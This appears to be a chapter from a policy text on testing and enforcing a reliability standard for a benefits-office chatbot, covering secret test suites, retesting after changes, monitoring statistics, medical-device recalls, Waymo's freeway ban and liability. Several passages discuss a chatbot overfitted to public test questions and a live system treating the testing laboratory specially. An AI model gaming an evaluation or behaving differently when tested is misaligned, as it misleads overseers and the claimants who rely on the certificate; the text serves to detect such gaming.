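To look for contamination and tuning, the benefits committee could write 6,000 questions to the same rules and have a computer divide them at random into two suites. It would publish one for practice and keep the other private. Since chance alone decided which questions went where, neither suite should be noticeably harder. Suppose a new chatbot then gets these results:

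| | Public suite | Private suite |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Serious failures | 12 | 30 |
| Measured rate | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Upper 95% confidence bound | 0.65% | 1.35% |
| Result with a 1% pass mark | Pass | Fail |

If the chatbot had no advantage on the public questions, each of its 42 failures would be equally likely to fall in either suite, and the chance of 12 or fewer falling in the public suite would be about 0.4%. That is unlikely enough that the laboratory should suspect overfitting. The laboratory doesn't have to prove overfitting, because the private result determines whether the chatbot passes.

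Smaller gaps are harder to detect. With 12 failures on the public suite and 19 on the private one, the same calculation gives 14%, which is too high to conclude that the gap is real. The private suite would need at least 23 failures to bring the chance below 5%. The laboratory can detect smaller gaps with the same questions if it compares failures of every kind, which are more common. If there were 36 on the public suite and 57 on the private one, the same ratio as 12 to 19, the chance would be about 2%.

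Comparing public and private results fails if the private questions are harder. Brooker and Hughes have published an "easy" tier of their aviation test and are holding back a harder one. The harder tier will help them rank strong models, but a lower score on it won't show whether a model has seen the public tier. The benefits committee will have the same problem when it writes new private questions in later years. It could run both suites on a chatbot that its maker froze before the public suite came out. If that chatbot had 27 failures on the public suite and 29 on the private one, the new questions would be only slightly harder, which could not explain a rise from 12 to 30 failures.

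### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | Contamination and tuning | A second suite to write and guard |
| Regular renewal | The same, and gaps in an old suite | Staff time every year, and results that are harder to compare over time |
| Fresh variants of old questions | Memorised answers | An officer has to check each variant |
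| Unannounced tests of the live chatbot | Special treatment of the laboratory | Small samples, and fake claimants in the office's statistics |
| Comparison with real conversations | All four problems | Grading real answers and protecting claimants' privacy |

When a laboratory tests a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question, so secret questions don't stay secret for long. AILuminate's hidden prompts face the same risk. It is safest to treat a secret question as exposed once it has been sent to a hosted model, at least for later tests of that developer's models.

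This means renewal takes a lot of work. If the office replaced 1,000 questions a year, and two officers each spent ten minutes on every question and its answer, the work would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks for one person. OpenAI calls the approach behind GDPval, a newer test of its own, resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. Variants take far less work, since a program can change a claimant's age and savings in seconds, but they test the same few rules as before and won't reveal a subject that the suite has left out.

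In an unannounced test, the laboratory would submit questions through the public website from ordinary phones over several weeks, so that nothing identified them as a test. Even 500 questions could expose a large deception. At the certified rate of 0.4%, the laboratory would expect two serious failures and would see six or more by chance less than 2% of the time. But a sample that small would usually fail to detect a live chatbot with a rate of 0.8%.

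The comparison with real conversations is the broadest check but also the hardest to interpret, because claimants may ask about different things from those in the suite. The laboratory would first have to weight both sets of results by the same operational profile and grade them by the same rules. If the failure rate in real conversations was still three times the test rate, the office would know that the certificate was misleading, even if it did not yet know why.

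### Secret questions and the right to appeal

Keeping test questions secret can be unfair to suppliers. A supplier that fails may lose the contract, and it can't challenge questions it has never seen. It would have reason to complain, since even a suite as carefully checked as SWE-bench Verified had many faults. Chinese developers have already failed regulators' unpublished tests without learning why. But if the laboratory shows every question to every supplier that fails, the questions will soon become public.

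The committee can reduce the conflict by publishing the method and keeping only the test questions private. Suppliers would know the definition of failure, the operational profile, the rules for the answer key, the pass mark and the statistics. They would also have 3,000 public questions of the same kind. They could then not complain that the test's requirements were hidden, though they could still dispute how the laboratory applied the rules to a particular question.

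The laboratory could confidentially show a failed supplier the questions its chatbot got wrong, and let a panel of benefits officers from another office hear the supplier's appeal. Suppose the chatbot had 25 serious failures, five more than the limit. The supplier would see those 25 questions and would have to win its appeal on at least five of them to pass. The laboratory would then retire all 25, fewer than 1% of the suite.

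A dishonest supplier could exploit this by submitting a chatbot that fails every question, just to see them. The standard could cap the number of questions shown at, say, 50, since a chatbot with many more failures than that is unlikely to win on appeal. Appeals are also biased, because suppliers will challenge answers that were wrongly failed but never those that were wrongly passed. The panel should therefore also recheck a random sample of passed answers and add any new failures to the count.

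## Enforcing the standard after a system is in use

The benefits chatbot passed its test with one version of the software, one set of benefit rules and one mix of questions. (All figures for the benefits office are illustrative.) Any of these can change within a week. The developer may replace the language model, a programmer may add a line to the hidden instructions, or a factory closure may bring thousands of people with questions that the chatbot handles badly. The certificate stays accurate only if someone decides which changes need a new test, monitors how the chatbot performs in use, and can make the supplier fix any problems.

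### Which changes need a new test

Grading a full test takes about 50 hours. If every change required one, suppliers would put off useful repairs. A standard could instead sort changes by how much they might affect the answers:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New language model, or a new task such as submitting claims | Full retest on 3,000 private questions |
| New hidden instructions, search software or filters | Partial retest comparing the old and new versions |
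| New savings limit or other benefit rule | Partial retest of every question the rule affects, plus a sample of the rest |
| New logo, or a new server running identical files | Record only |

The laboratory puts the same questions to both versions, and the officers grade only those where the advice differs. Suppose the new version gets ten questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects two of the old one's errors. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 2% of the time, so the laboratory should order a full retest. It should always compare new versions with the certified version, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed.

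The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A maker often has to test a change to know whether it affects compliance. Without a numerical pass mark, a maker could also argue that a system still complied after its failure rate doubled. An office that edits the hidden instructions itself may take on the maker's legal duties, because these fall on anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

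American medical-device law lets makers get some changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, replaced by a new edition in August 2025) divides such a plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a method for developing and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The maker must still submit a new application for significant changes outside the plan, but only has to document minor ones. An FDA official complained, in remarks reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that companies keep proposing plans for changes that never needed an application.

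The FDA also guards against gradual decline. A maker who wants to show that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as it was authorised, without any changes later made under the older device's plan.

A change control plan would suit the savings limit well, because everyone knows the government will raise it one day. The supplier could describe the change as "any new amount, age or date in the benefit rules". Two officers would rewrite the affected answers, and the chatbot would have to get all of them right and meet the usual failure rate on 500 unrelated questions. The main risk is that some answers would still quote the old limit, so the supplier would keep the old version ready and direct savings questions to an adviser if the update failed. A new language model is a poor candidate for such a plan, because nobody can list in advance what it will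 do differently.

A system's failure rate can rise without any change by the supplier if users start asking different kinds of questions. In the chatbot's operational profile, 5% of questions concern a recent change in circumstances, and the chatbot gets a tenth of those wrong. If redundancies raised that share to 20%, and questions about a single rule fell from 80% to 65%, failures of all kinds would rise from 1.2% of answers to about 2.6%. The office should therefore sort a sample of questions by type each month and reweight the test results when the mix changes.

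### Watching the chatbot in use

The most reliable check is to have benefits officers grade randomly chosen conversations, with personal details removed, by the rules of the original test. Suppose the office reviews 2,300 conversations a month. It would expect about 9 serious failures at the certified rate of 0.4%, and about 18 at 0.8%. An alarm set at 15 or more failures would catch a doubled rate in a given month about 82% of the time, and would go off by chance slightly less than 5% of the time if the rate had not changed. Fifteen is also the lowest number of failures at which a sample this size no longer shows that the system meets the 1% pass mark.

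At two minutes per conversation, the review takes about 77 hours a month. The office can save time by concentrating on the kinds of conversation in which serious failures occur. If 30% of conversations end with advice not to apply, or to apply later, and all the serious failures are among them, reviewing 690 of those is as informative as reviewing 2,300 drawn from all conversations. A small sample of the others would test whether serious failures occur there too.

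If the office repeats the check every month, a 5% risk of a false alarm each time adds up to about a 45% risk of at least one over a year, and staff soon learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Raising the threshold to 19 failures would bring the yearly risk below 5%, but the office would then have less than a 50% chance of noticing a doubled failure rate in any one month.

A better method is the cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. The office starts a score at zero, adds 1 for each serious failure and subtracts 1/175 for each conversation reviewed, never letting the score fall below zero. Every 175 conversations therefore subtract 1 point. Their failures add 0.7 points on average at a failure rate of 0.4%, so the score tends to fall, but at 0.8% they add 1.4 points and it tends to rise. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches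 7, a chatbot that stayed at 0.4% would trigger a false alarm about once in 118,000 reviewed conversations, or roughly once in four years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about 2,600 conversations on average, or five weeks.

An alarm doesn't prove that the chatbot has got worse. The upper confidence bound on its failure rate in the original test was 0.65%, and if that had been the true rate from the start, the alarm would go off after about 5,200 conversations. Even a failure rate of 0.8% is low enough to pass. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation and a retest, and the chatbot should be suspended if it fails the retest or if its failures endanger people in the meantime.

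### Why complaints undercount failures

An eligible person who is told not to apply usually has no reason to doubt the answer. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and 400 serious failures. If one victim in twenty discovers the mistake, and one in five of those complains, the office gets an average of four complaints a month. If the failure rate doubled, the average would rise to eight, but even at the original rate the office would get eight or more by chance about one month in twenty.

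Complaints also give a distorted picture of which failures occur. Someone wrongly told to apply finds out when the office rejects the claim, and may complain. Someone wrongly turned away never gets a rejection letter, and so may never learn of the mistake. A complaints file could therefore consist mostly of the less serious failures and include few of the most serious ones.

People don't always report even physical harm. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, cites a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of crashes that cause injuries. Complaints are still valuable because they can reveal a subject that the test suite left out, and one report may reveal a fault that affects hundreds of people. The office should investigate each complaint but leave the number of complaints out of its failure rate.

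### What reports on medical devices reveal

The FDA has collected recalls and adverse-event reports for AI devices for years. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. This was only an association, but it supports testing before sale, and the early recalls suggest that monitoring should be heaviest in the first year.

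Recalls do not directly measure failures, however. A maker that looks diligently for faults may recall a device more often than a careless one. The 890 devices without a recall may include some that hardly anyone used.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving medical devices, reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data fed into the device contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but those events were about four times as likely to cause harm. A laboratory that tests only the software would miss the equivalent problems with the benefits chatbot, such as a claimant leaving out a partner's savings or an adviser reading the chatbot's answer aloud without checking it.

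*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on devices approved from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, and many reports lacked basic information. The researchers concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. The system also does not count how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports. The benefits office's server, by contrast, can count every conversation.

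### The powers an enforcer needs

Monitoring achieves little if the supplier can ignore the results. An enforcer has to be able to demand information, obtain the product and test it, order repairs, take it off the market and punish refusal. European and American law provide most of these powers:

| Power | High-risk AI in the EU | Medical devices in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Documents and test data, with source code as a last resort | Inspections, and makers' reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
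| Purchase and test | Authorities may obtain samples under a cover identity | Inspectors may take samples |
| Corrective orders | Repair or withdrawal within 15 working days at most | Orders to warn users and to repair, replace or refund |
| Recall | Yes | Yes, for risks of death or serious harm, though most recalls are voluntary |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines, and seizures or injunctions through the courts |

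The power to use a cover identity matters most for a chatbot, because it lets an authority submit questions as an ordinary claimant. The AI Act allows authorities to do this remotely.

Large companies face the higher of the two maximum fines, and small companies face the lower. A supplier with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €300,000, which might be less than it saved by skipping a retest. An order to switch the chatbot off would probably deter it more. Each EU country decides how far it may fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office that built its own chatbot might face no fine.

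According to the European Parliament, enforcement of the Act's applicable rules started on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems are still a year away and will include reporting serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act defines such incidents mainly as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A lost benefit payment might not qualify, so the benefits standard should require its own incident reports.

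### Waymo and the closed freeways

In November 2026 a regulator had to act against Waymo's driverless cars despite their excellent average safety record. By the end of June, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (about 180 instead of about 1,020).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".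 Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The 82% figure couldn't resolve the regulator's concern. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes with injuries, and the freeway incidents caused no injuries. A car that drives past road workers and happens to miss them adds nothing to the crash rate, although most people would call that a serious failure. A standard for robotaxis would need to count such events separately, much as the benefits standard counts eligible people turned away.

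The choice of measure affects even the ranking of cities. In Waymo's analysis, San Francisco shows the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, counted crashes likely to be serious enough for a police report. It found that the cars' crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Both studies favour the cars, but a regulator setting a limit for San Francisco would have very different figures to work from depending on which study it used.

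Earlier repairs had also failed to solve the problem. After similar incidents in May, California imposed restrictions and Waymo paused its freeway rides. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a federal agency is also examining whether an update meant to stop the cars from passing school buses had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. An enforcer should therefore require a test of each repair and see the result before the product returns to full use.

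Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven by older versions are uncertain evidence about today's cars. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total and that dividing the data by version would leave too little on each for firm conclusions. Both are right, which is a good reason to test each new version before release as well as count crashes afterwards.

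A ban can do harm if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo did not have the data to show that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, though they may be. California limited the possible harm by letting the city service continue, and it will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective repairs. The benefits office could similarly restrict only part of its chatbot, for example by sending questions about jointly held savings to advisers and letting the chatbot answer the rest.

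### What a certificate should mean in court

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly answered that he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

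A certificate should not have changed that outcome. The benefits chatbot's certificate predicts about 4,000 serious failures in a million conversations, so the office could hardly claim that a mistake was unforeseeable. The certificate is better evidence of whether the office took reasonable care when it chose and supervised the product. A fair arrangement would have the office compensate the claimant and then recover the money from the supplier if the failure rate had exceeded the contract's limit.

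In product law, how much approval protects a maker from lawsuits already depends on how strict the review was. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims against the maker of a medical device. In 1996 the Court had refused similar protection for a device cleared only as equivalent to an older one. The difference gives makers a reason to go through the stricter review, but the protection can leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

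The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, but a maker that complies can still be liable. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so a claimant who lost six months of benefits would have to rely on other law.

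### Insurance and purchasing

Insurers can use a measured failure rate more directly than courts can. If each serious failure cost £500 on average, a failure rate of 0.4% would mean losses of £2 million per million conversations. At the upper confidence bound of 0.65%, the losses would be £3.25 million, so a larger test that narrowed the gap might lower premiums by enough to cover its cost. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers certain losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

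Insurers cannot spread the risk of AI failures as easily as the risk of car accidents. If twenty offices use the same model, one bad update could cause failures in all of them on the same day. Insurers may therefore cap their payments or insist on delayed updates. They also have a reason to demand field monitoring, since the certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory tested.

A buyer can make a standard binding where no law does. The European accessibility standard EN 301 549, first published in 2014, was written for public purchases of information technology. Companies that wanted government contracts could not ignore it, and the EU later used it to support a law on accessible public websites. A benefits ministry could require every local office to buy only chatbots that meet the standard. Under EU purchasing law, it would also have to accept products that met an equivalent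 standard.

The contract needs to cover the years after the purchase. It could let the office withhold a tenth of the price until the first year's monitoring is complete, require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and allow the office to suspend the chatbot without a penalty. These terms work only if the office can manage without the chatbot. An office that has dismissed its telephone advisers may keep using a failing product because the alternative is no advice. Purchasing rules also don't cover private websites that advise claimants, so applying the standard to them would require a law.

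### Downloaded models and foreign suppliers

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's latest recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo runs the fleet and can update the software itself. The developer of a model with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can't update every copy itself, because anyone may have copied the file, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

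In practice, the duty should fall on whoever turns the model into a product. For the benefits office, that is the supplier, which must follow warnings about the model, install corrections and retest. A register of certified products that lists each model file's digital fingerprint would let an authority find every office that uses a faulty file. The register would not cover people who run the model privately, so this kind of enforcement offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

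Downloaded weights also have an advantage for an ordinary office, because a developer cannot replace them overnight and the laboratory can keep an exact copy for later tests.

Suppliers abroad are harder to fine or inspect. The AI Act requires non-EU makers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the documents and cooperate with the authorities. An authority can also order the product off the EU market, whether or not it collects a fine. The benefits office should still keep its own copies of the test records and logs, and hold on to the tenth of the price it has withheld, in case the supplier stops responding.
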